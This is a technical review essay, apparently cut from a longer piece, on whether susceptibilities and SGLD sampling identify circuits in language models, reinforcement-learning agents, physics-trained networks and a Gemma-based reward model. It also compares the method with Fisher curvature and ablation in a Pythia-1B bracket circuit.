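To use attribution patching, a researcher must choose a pair of inputs and a prediction, so finding the induction circuit this way requires already suspecting that the model copies earlier text. A researcher can compute a response matrix without that suspicion, and a fair comparison has to account for this difference.

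In the first test, researchers would choose the target behaviour in advance for both methods. They would collect contexts with repeated rare pairs and make a second version of each in which the first pair no longer matches, as in the "Later Art" example. For every head, they would compute the exact patching effect, the attribution-patching estimate and integrated gradients with ten points. They would also average the head's susceptibilities over the repeated tokens, using the component covariance and subtracting the average over all heads in the layer. They would then rank the heads within each layer by each method. A method's score would be the number of labelled heads that come first, excluding the current-token heads.

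In the second test, researchers would give neither method a pattern. For each token in ordinary text, they would take the gradient of its loss with respect to every head's output and multiply it by the change that would bring that output to its average. The results estimate the effect of mean ablation and form a table of the same shape as the response matrix. Researchers would apply the same standardisation and principal component analysis to both tables, and decide beforehand which components count.

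Neither table would take much more compute than the other. In the original study, Baker and colleagues ran about 13 million forward passes per model to obtain susceptibilities for roughly 2.1 million tokens, or about six passes per token. The gradient table needs one backward pass per token, which usually takes about as long as two forward passes.

If the gradient table separated the same heads in all four models, researchers wouldn't need to sample the posterior to find this circuit. If only the susceptibilities separated them, the evidence for susceptibilities would be much stronger than it is now, because the most obvious alternative that takes less compute would have failed on the same tokens. The two tables could also disagree on many individual tokens and still identify the same heads, because the gradient table is based on slopes and the susceptibility table, near a minimum, mainly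 on curvature.

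## Does the agreement hold in other and larger models?

The evidence that susceptibilities recover a circuit comes from four attention-only transformers with 3 million parameters each. Ordinary language models are larger and contain multilayer perceptron blocks, so the method may not work on them. Researchers have since measured susceptibilities in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a game-playing network, networks that learn from simulated physics, and a 9-billion-parameter reward model. But nobody had mapped the circuits of these models beforehand, so the results are harder to check.

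### Clusters in Pythia-14M

The largest study of ordinary language models is *Towards Spectroscopy*, which Timaeus researchers presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M, such as attention heads, responded to each token. These measurements represent each token in its context as a point in a 32-dimensional space.

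If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the components should respond to them similarly and their points should be close together. A cluster may therefore correspond to a pattern that the model has learned. Two points can also be close because the model has never learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

Before looking for clusters, the researchers removed most of the response shared by all components, as described earlier. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points. To judge whether a group of tokens is a cluster, they used its conductance, which is roughly

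$$\frac{\text{total strength of links leaving the group}}{\text{total strength of all links from its members}}.$$

If the links from a group's members have a total strength of 1,000, of which 50 comes from links leading outside the group, the conductance is 0.05 and the group is well separated. For a small group of randomly chosen tokens, almost every link leads outside, so the conductance is close to 1.

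The algorithm finds groups with low conductance as follows:

1. Choose a random starting token from those not yet removed.
2. Follow links at random from token to token, returning to the start with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Score each token by how often this walk visits it. With the settings used, about 10,000 tokens receive a score above zero.
3. Sort the tokens by score and cut the list where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance.
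4. If these make up more than 99% of the scored tokens, the start was probably in the dense main body of points, so remove all the scored tokens. If there are fewer than 20 of them, remove only the start. Otherwise, save them as a cluster and remove them.
5. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, and together they contain about 64% of the sample. The listed settings include no upper limit on conductance, so some clusters may be much better separated than others.

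Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and a full stop in a decimal number is separate from one that ends a sentence. The slashes in fractions, dates and web addresses are in three different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters *h*, *u* and *y* when they are variables in a multiplication.

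Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens well.

Much of this structure may still be superficial. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, about the variety of two or three equally common tokens. A measure that mainly reflected which token came next would also produce many easily labelled clusters. Clusters that separate identical tokens by their use are better evidence, because this requires information from the context.

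The researchers also repeated the analysis with random noise around the trained weights in place of samples from the local posterior. This still gave 288 clusters, but they contained only about 21% of the tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. So the loss shapes the clusters, though random noise alone produces many of them.

### What a match with an autoencoder feature means

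A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it because many of these features correspond to recognisable patterns, such as closing brackets in code.

No suitable autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. For each cluster, they sampled up to 30 tokens, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. They counted a feature as unusually active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% of its activations in that stretch of text. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens.

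By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. One matching feature was active on 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, but on only 0.2% of tokens from other clusters. Almost all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they didn't match just because they were active everywhere.

*Towards Spectroscopy* gives no match rate for randomly formed clusters, but we can estimate one. A feature can be unusually active on only about a tenth of the positions in a text. If the 30 tokens had nothing in common, a given feature would have about a $3 \times 10^{-19}$ chance of being unusually active on at least 24 of them. Even with roughly 98,000 features to try, the expected match rate is practically zero.

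However, random tokens are too easy a comparison. Many autoencoder features respond to one particular token, so a group of only commas could have a match even if it was formed without using susceptibilities. A fairer baseline would use groups of the same sizes, formed from the next token alone or from the next token and the one before it. If half of those groups also had matches, we could conclude little about susceptibilities from the 50.8%.

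The unmatched clusters are also hard to interpret. Several autoencoder features can be active on one token, while the clustering algorithm puts each token in at most one cluster, so two good descriptions of the same model need not match one to one. Some clusters may also go unmatched because the comparison is between two different models.

Even a perfect match rate with autoencoder features would be weaker evidence than recovering the induction circuit. Researchers had identified that circuit's heads from their attention and confirmed that removing them damages the expected predictions. An autoencoder feature shows that a pattern is present in the activations, but the model may make little use of it. Both methods also analyse responses to the same kind of text, so they could pick up obvious regularities in the text without revealing how the model makes its predictions. The induction test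 could also have failed by selecting the wrong heads, while the match doesn't involve particular heads at all.

### Larger Pythia models and their cost

The researchers then measured susceptibilities in five larger Pythia models. When they rebuilt the network of links from a larger model's responses, the original clusters still had conductances well below 1, unlike random groups of tokens. The patterns therefore persist to some extent in models up to 100 times as large. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because clusters dominated by a few tokens would persist under any measure that depends strongly on the token.

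Searching for new clusters in the larger models was less successful.

| Parameters in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

A larger model has presumably learned more patterns, so the fall suggests a problem with the method. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder with more parameters, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many patterns may blur together. Most of the clusters they found in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

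They think larger models may need dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Principal component analysis alone is unlikely to be enough, because it can't return more patterns than there are components. In Pythia-14M, the limit is 32 patterns, all at right angles to one another, compared with 510 clusters.

Cost is a further obstacle. Baker and colleagues put it at about $2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for one of Pythia-1.4B, which comes to roughly $5 and $13 per attention head. The clustering study used 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days on each of these models, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours per model. Baker and colleagues expected no major obstacles to using the sampler on larger models, but said the main limit was the need for separate samples for every component.

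A better test would use a larger model with a known circuit. The most obvious candidate is the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2, which handles the names task described earlier. It includes heads that make the model *less* likely to copy a name, so it could also be used to test whether positive susceptibilities identify suppression. Baker and colleagues discuss this circuit as related work, but neither they nor *Towards Spectroscopy* compares it with a response matrix. The evidence from the larger Pythia models shows that susceptibilities produce recognisable patterns, but not that they find the right heads.

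### A mouse that learns to find cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied a network that controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner. They replaced the loss with the regret, which is the gap between the network's average reward and the best possible one, and gave extra weight to one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese instead of to a token. They measured the response of six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the grid, two later layers and an output layer.

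In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random place in the rest. Earlier work had already shown that the network learns in three phases:

- **Blind:** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, whatever the grid looks like.
- **Corner-seeking:** the mouse heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it can.
- **Cheese-seeking:** the mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

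The susceptibilities fit these known phases. The convolutional blocks accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the blind phase, as expected of a network that ignores the grid, but dominated from the second phase onwards. However, the refined learning coefficient showed the same shift, so the susceptibilities added little on this point.

They also revealed structure the researchers had not known about. During the blind phase, two groups of starting positions formed narrow streaks in the plots. In one group, the cheese is just right of the top-left corner and the mouse is in the left column. In the other, the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse is in the top row. The researchers suspected that these positions later helped the network learn to seek the cheese, so they trained new networks without those positions.

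| Training | Networks that reached the cheese-seeking phase |
|---|---|
| All starting positions | 96 of 105 (91%) |
| Without a control group of positions | 89 of 100 (89%) |
| Without the streak positions | 67 of 100 (67%) |

The difference between the last two rows is nearly four standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify training data that matter for a later change. But we could also explain the result without susceptibilities. From a streak position, a mouse that heads for the corner ends up one step from the cheese, so a single exploratory move earns a reward. Someone who thought about the game might have picked out the same positions.

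The susceptibilities also separated two groups of starting positions early in the third phase, when the mouse could already find cheese anywhere. One group was the positions below and to the right of the cheese, from which heading for the corner had already worked. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simpler procedure for these positions and built a more complex one for the rest. Their explanation relies on treating a susceptibility as the rate at which a component's complexity changes, but the two can have opposite signs.

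In networks trained only on random placements, no direction had an advantage, but the susceptibilities still singled out one or two directions in 79% of 101 training runs. These directions varied from run to run. The researchers then tried to push the networks away from particular directions by altering their internal activations. On average, the networks were harder to push away from the directions the susceptibilities had singled out. So the division seems to reflect something in the network, though nobody had mapped it independently beforehand.

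### Networks that learn from simulated physics

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, the researchers trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites. They kept only grids that percolate, meaning a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The transformer reads the sites in order, starting from the bottom row, and predicts each one. The underlying probability $h$ that a site is occupied varied from 0.35 to 0.6.

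At some points, the sites already read leave only one way to complete a path, so the next site must be occupied. The researchers could identify all these critical sites in advance from the rules of the system, which gave them an exact reference. They did not know which values of $h$ would best teach the network to percolate, so they used susceptibilities to find out.

The susceptibility computed from all sites did not answer this question. It was negative when $h$ was below the training average of about 0.475 and positive when $h$ was above it, and it shrank towards zero as training continued. The researchers concluded that it showed how well the network had adapted to the mixture of training data. When they included only the loss at critical sites, the susceptibility was positive for all values of $h$ and largest when $h$ was small. They took this to mean that sparser grids make percolation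 easier to learn.

To test this, the researchers retrained the network with a larger share of either sparse or dense grids. Networks that saw more of the sparse grids learned sooner to generate clusters that stretched across the grid. The prediction was correct, but the researchers had to know which sites mattered before they could make it. The result is also fairly unsurprising, because a sparse grid offers few alternative paths and so probably has more critical sites.

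A second network learned to simulate particles that fall and collide in a box. A susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. The researchers knew from the physics that collisions were important, so this tested whether the sign change coincided with the learning of a known ability. Both experiments measured the loss of the whole network, so neither can show whether susceptibilities identify the right internal parts.

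This study is also the most independent from the group that developed the method. Its researchers worked at the University of Melbourne, Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The first author, however, has since moved to Resolution, where Wang and Murfet now work.

### Changing the biases of a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* is the largest application so far. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Reward models tend to favour long answers with headings and lists, even when a plainer answer is correct.

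The researchers already knew about this bias and measured it with the RM-Bench benchmark. In its Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Hard comparisons, the wrong answer is the longer or more formatted one, and in the Normal comparisons the two answers match in style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

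They measured how extra weight on each training pair would change the expected loss on each type of comparison. They then used patterning to choose weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, and retrained the model with those weights. A second version had 15 targets, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. The table gives the average accuracy over five training seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

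| | Original | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Average accuracy barely changed, so the model relied less on style but did not get better overall at recognising correct answers. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points for chat but by only 0.3 for code.

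Unlike the earlier reweighting of induction tokens, this experiment included a simple baseline, which reweighted the pairs by length alone. The baseline overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than reweighting by susceptibilities did. The susceptibilities therefore contained useful information beyond length. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features from a sparse autoencoder without retraining, raised a different reward model's accuracy on Hard comparisons by a similar amount, 13.2 points.

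Patterning with three targets also had a serious side effect. Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, because patterning had sharply reduced the weight of these pairs. When they restored the normal weights and retrained the model, accuracy fell by only 13 points and the Hard gain remained. This confirmed much of their explanation, which nobody had proposed before the experiment.

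RM-Bench both defined the targets and measured success, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. The changes in the weights were also too large for the linear theory to guarantee the result. With three targets, about 5% of the weights became negative, which the researchers handled by swapping which answer counted as better. The targets were losses of the whole model, so the experiment shows that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data at this scale, but it doesn't test whether they can find a circuit.

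The measurements took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each set of targets needed another full training run. But the weights can be reused in other models without new measurements. The three-target weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B. The gain was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

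## Can the sampling be trusted, and does it add anything to curvature?

Researchers calculated all the susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions described so far from SGLD draws. Nobody knows the true local posterior of a transformer, so researchers can't check the draws against it. Even perfect draws would be unnecessary if averages over them depended only on how sharply the loss curves at the trained weights, because researchers could measure that curvature directly.

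### Similar draws and oversized steps

With Baker and colleagues' settings, successive draws are correlated, so they contain less information than independent ones. For the loss in a nearly flat direction, a chain of 100 draws is worth about 16 independent draws, and four chains are worth about 64. If a token's loss has a true correlation of 0.3 with the overall loss, an estimate of that correlation from 64 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.11, so the estimated susceptibility of a single token can be quite imprecise.

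In steep directions, successive draws are less alike, but the steps may be too long. For a quadratic loss with curvature $a$, each update multiplies the displacement by

$$1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}(n\beta a + \gamma)$$

before adding noise. With the same settings and a curvature of 10, this factor is 0.7, and the variance of the draws is 18% larger than it should be. With a curvature of 100, the factor is −0.65. The weight then tends to jump across the minimum at each update, and the variance is 5.7 times too large. Above a curvature of about 123, the jumps keep growing and the chain diverges.

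A real loss may level off far from the minimum, so a chain that overshoots could settle among damaged models instead of failing visibly. A completed run therefore doesn't show that the step size was small enough.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs that SGLD converges limit how fast the gradient can grow, typically to a linear rate at most. The gradient of $w^4$ is $4w^3$, which grows faster. If each update subtracts 0.01 times the gradient, a weight at 1 moves to 0.96, but a weight at 10 moves to −30 and then to 1,050. A chain that stays near the minimum avoids this problem, but no existing theorem guarantees that it will stay there.

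### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. The output depends only on the product of these matrices, and many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the network's solutions are degenerate, like those of ordinary networks. Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, so researchers can measure a sampler's error.

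One study compared plain SGLD with four other samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Each sampler's average error was close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step to each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked the estimates correctly more often, which matters more than absolute accuracy when researchers compare attention heads.

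Plain SGLD's estimates were consistently too low at the most degenerate solutions but accurate at less degenerate ones. Such an error could change a ranking of heads, because some heads may be more degenerate than others.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the learning coefficients of single attention heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer. The true values are unknown, so they could check only whether the estimates were consistent. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned no valid number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one with no obvious warning. Hoogland also helped develop both susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, so this criticism comes from within the research group.

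Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions are covariances, but the benchmark measures averages, and no benchmark with known answers seems to exist for covariances. Varying the settings is a weaker check. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and that both are part of the definition of the local posterior. Changing them therefore changes the quantity being estimated as well as the quality of the estimate.

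The closest thing to a sensitivity test for susceptibilities is the random-noise control in *Towards Spectroscopy*. It showed that the loss affects the clusters, but it did not show that the samples follow the intended distribution.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports the most detailed outside test of this kind of sampling. The three researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether learning coefficients agree with the causal roles of components in Pythia-1B, a public language model with 1 billion parameters.

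They needed to identify a circuit without using the learning coefficient, so they chose a task with a known solution. The model reads nested brackets of up to four types, as in "( [ ] )", and must predict the next closing bracket. A program can do this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open with the most recent on top.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting the correct closing bracket, which is its top prediction 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

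The model has 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, or 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, looked at attention patterns, and replaced the outputs of components along particular paths. They assigned 26 components to five stages:

1. The MLP block and all eight heads in layer 0 encode the current token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 1 to 5 and three early heads update the stack.
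3. Five heads between layers 7 and 14 read which type of bracket must close next.
4. The MLP block in layer 11 turns that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLP blocks adjust the final prediction.

The evidence for this circuit is good. The second-stage components write information about the stack along 24 directions in the model's vectors. Removing those directions lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. None of this work used the geometry of the loss, so the circuit is an independent standard.

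### Draws that no longer resemble the trained model

Ji and colleagues then asked how far SGLD draws move from the trained weights. They defined a region in which the model still behaves almost as before. Inside it, the new predictions differ from the old ones by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. They also limited how far the weights could move.

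They ran SGLD on five single components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints each. The first two rows of the table use $\gamma = 100$ and the other standard settings of DevInterp, Timaeus's library for this kind of sampling. The third row uses the weaker settings from their own sweep over all components. Displacements are multiples of the typical weight size. The values are medians, except for the whole-model loss, which comes from the final checkpoint.

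| Settings | Displacement | KL divergence | Whole-model loss (trained: 1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small steps | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Standard, steps ten times larger | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Own sweep | 4.76 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| $\gamma = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

Only the chains in the last row ended inside the region. In the third row, the damaged model had a loss of 10.56, close to the 10.83 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens.

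The first row shows a different failure. The gradient steps fine-tuned the model on the small batch of strings, so the loss fell below its starting value. Most of the resulting learning-coefficient estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

A better sampler alone would not fix this. With $\gamma = 100$, the local posterior itself allows an irrelevant weight to vary by 0.1, while Ji and colleagues' figures imply a typical weight of only about 0.02. Keeping the draws within a twentieth of the typical weight would require a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. The loss would then have almost no effect on the chain, and the draws would be little more than random noise around the trained weights.

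With the $\gamma$ of 300 that Baker and colleagues used, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$, more than twice the typical weight in Pythia-1B. But their transformer is much narrower, and narrow networks usually have larger weights, so we can't assume the same ratio for it. The noise would be about as large as a typical weight of 0.06, but only a fifth as large as a typical weight of 0.3. Measuring the trained model's weights would settle this in minutes.

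The whole-model draws are the greater concern because they enter the published estimator for every head. In the sweep by Ji and colleagues, noise of only about 0.03 per weight reduced Pythia-1B to near-random guessing. Similar damage to the small transformer's whole-model draws would support the suspicion that the estimator produces much of the response all the heads share. Baker and colleagues recorded the loss at every draw, so they could check for this damage without new sampling.

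Kreer and colleagues used a much stronger penalty for language models. It lets an irrelevant weight vary by only 0.0045, so they run the opposite risk, that the loss barely affects the draws.

### What the estimate contains near the trained weights

Ji and colleagues therefore stopped relying on SGLD to stay in the region. For their main measurements, they drew random perturbations of one component at a time, with sizes measured relative to that component's typical weight, and kept only those inside the region. They used the KL divergence from the trained model instead of the usual loss, so the trained weights are exactly at a minimum.

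Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and the learning-coefficient estimate has an exact formula. If $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, then

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix. Each direction contributes between zero and one half. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.045, one with curvature 10 contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 100 contributes 0.45.

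When $n\beta$ is very large, every curved direction contributes almost one half, so the estimate is about half the number of curved directions. When $n\beta$ is small, the estimate is approximately $\frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\sum_i \mu_i$, which is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, called the Fisher trace.

In Pythia-1B, the estimate that researchers hope will count directions never stabilized as $n\beta$ varied. Near the highest values in the main analysis, it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in $n\beta$, because there was no clear gap between steep and flat directions. No value of $n\beta$ therefore stands out as giving a component's true coefficient.

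### What the quartic part adds

Sampling could still reveal something that curvature misses. If we average over perturbations in both directions, the odd terms cancel, and the average loss at a perturbation size $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = A r^2 + B r^4 + \dots$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $A$ is half the Fisher trace, and $B$ measures how the average loss departs from a parabola. For a single weight with $K = u^2/2 + u^4$, the average is $r^2/2 + 3r^4$. The quartic term is 6% of the quadratic term at $r = 0.1$ and six times as large at $r = 1$.

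Ji and colleagues found that the quartic part was tiny inside the region. For perturbations of 2.5% of the typical weight, the average loss differed from the quadratic prediction by about 0.04%. At 20%, where many draws were leaving the region, the quartic part was only 2.4% of the estimate. Near the trained weights, then, sampling added almost no information about the average loss beyond what the curvature provided.

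SGLD draws far outside the region did contain information beyond curvature. After adjustment for the Fisher trace, the SGLD estimates correlated at 0.50 with the quartic coefficient $B$ over training. But $B$ followed a trend common to most components, and higher values went with slightly *smaller* ablation effects, so the extra information did not identify the components that mattered for the task.

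### Curvature compared with ablation

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues compared each component's learning-coefficient estimate with the effect of zero-ablating it. They used a Metropolis sampler, which measures the loss after each proposed move before accepting or rejecting it, and so avoids the errors that long steps cause in SGLD. The rank correlation was 0.64 over all 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks.

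The relation is reasonably strong, but the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997). The result therefore supports curvature as a guide to causal importance but gives no reason to sample.

On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and among the heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and nobody had identified the circuit for natural text. Even so, the drop is a clear reason not to generalise from the artificial task.

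The correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text when the researchers added the same absolute amount of noise to every weight, instead of noise in proportion to each weight's typical size. The penalty in susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions also treats all weights equally, so these higher correlations may be the closer comparison. However, the noise was only 0.001 per weight, far less than Baker and colleagues allow.

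They also followed curvature and ablation effects over 154 checkpoints. The next table shows how closely *changes* in each measure from one checkpoint to the next tracked changes in ablation effects, after adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The last column pairs each component's measure with the whole model's median ablation effect instead of the component's own.

| Measure | All components | Circuit components | Whole-model median |
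|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of curved directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Fisher information of the output gain | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace tracked the median effect almost as well as it tracked the component's own effect, so most of the 0.51 came from a trend shared across the model. Some of it was still specific to the component, since for 82% of components the trace matched the component's own ablation effects better than it typically matched those of other components.

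The count of curved directions was more specific to each component but barely followed the growth of the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important along directions that the data already constrained. The count can therefore stay almost the same while a circuit gets stronger. Suppose $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and one curvature rises from 100 to 1,000. That direction's contribution to the trace grows tenfold, but its contribution to the count rises only from 0.495 to 0.4995.

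The output gain is a single number that scales everything a component writes. Its Fisher information measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in that gain. Zero-ablation sets the same output to zero, so it is unsurprising that the two measures agree closely. But the gain measure takes only a few forward passes, and once the researchers adjusted for it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to ablation (0.07). The gain measure is therefore worth trying before sampling when the goal is to find which components matter for a task.

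### Redundant heads

Measuring one component at a time can also miss redundant heads. At step 32,000, removing all eight layer 0 heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them separately added up to 0.08.

Two heads with strengths $a$ and $b$ could have the combined output $a + b - ab$. The output is 1 as long as either strength is 1, but it falls to zero if both strengths do. When both strengths start at 1, each head seems to have no effect and no curvature when varied alone, although the model needs at least one of them.

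Susceptibilities computed with only one head's weights free to vary have the same weakness. Ji and colleagues tried to detect such interactions by measuring the joint effects of pairs of components on the predictions that the Fisher matrix doesn't capture. Over training, this measure's correlation with the interaction in joint ablations was only about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

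### How much of this applies to susceptibilities?

Ji and colleagues measured neither susceptibilities nor Bayesian influence functions, so their results are relevant to both only because the methods share a sampler and local posterior. They also studied one model on one artificial task, used mostly one batch of strings, and ran SGLD with different settings from Baker and colleagues.

Their finding about averages doesn't transfer directly to covariances either. Suppose the overall loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction of a head's weights and 1 in another. Token A's loss has a curvature of 10 in the steep direction and 0 in the other, while token B's loss has 0 in the steep direction and 10 in the other. If the draws spread equally in both directions, the two tokens' losses rise by the same amount on average, but token A's covariance with the overall loss is ten times token B's.

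That difference is still about curvature, because it depends on whether a token's steep directions overlap with the head's. Researchers could calculate this overlap from second derivatives, without a sampler. If the overlaps separated the induction heads as well as the published susceptibilities do, the sampling would add nothing to curvature for this circuit.

The best defence of the published results is that a covariance over imperfect draws may still rank heads usefully. Each draw damages a head to a different degree, and the covariance picks out the tokens whose losses rise most as the damage increases. Ablation is useful in a similar way. The induction heads stood out in four separately trained models, each with its own draws, and random sampling errors would be unlikely to produce that agreement.

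The data from Ji and colleagues give this defence a little support. Over training, their SGLD estimates correlated at 0.46 with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket from the model's internal vectors. None of their local measures tracked this nearly as well. However, the correlation almost disappeared for changes between adjacent checkpoints (0.02), so it reflects a slow trend more than a precise moment of learning.

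The four models also used the same sampler and settings, so a systematic error could affect all of them. If the draws are badly damaged models, susceptibilities become a graded form of ablation. They could still help us find circuits, but we could no longer interpret them as responses to a small shift in the data, because the covariance formula guarantees that interpretation only for draws from the local posterior.

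Researchers could test both the sampling and its interpretation by recomputing the small transformer's response matrix with $\gamma$ set to 300, 3,000 and 30,000, using both plain SGLD and a Metropolis sampler, and reporting the loss at every draw. They could also include a control with random noise of the same size. If the induction heads still separated when the loss barely rose, and did so more clearly than with random noise, both the sampling and its interpretation would be much better supported. If they separated only when the loss rose sharply, the result would depend on large-scale damage to the heads.
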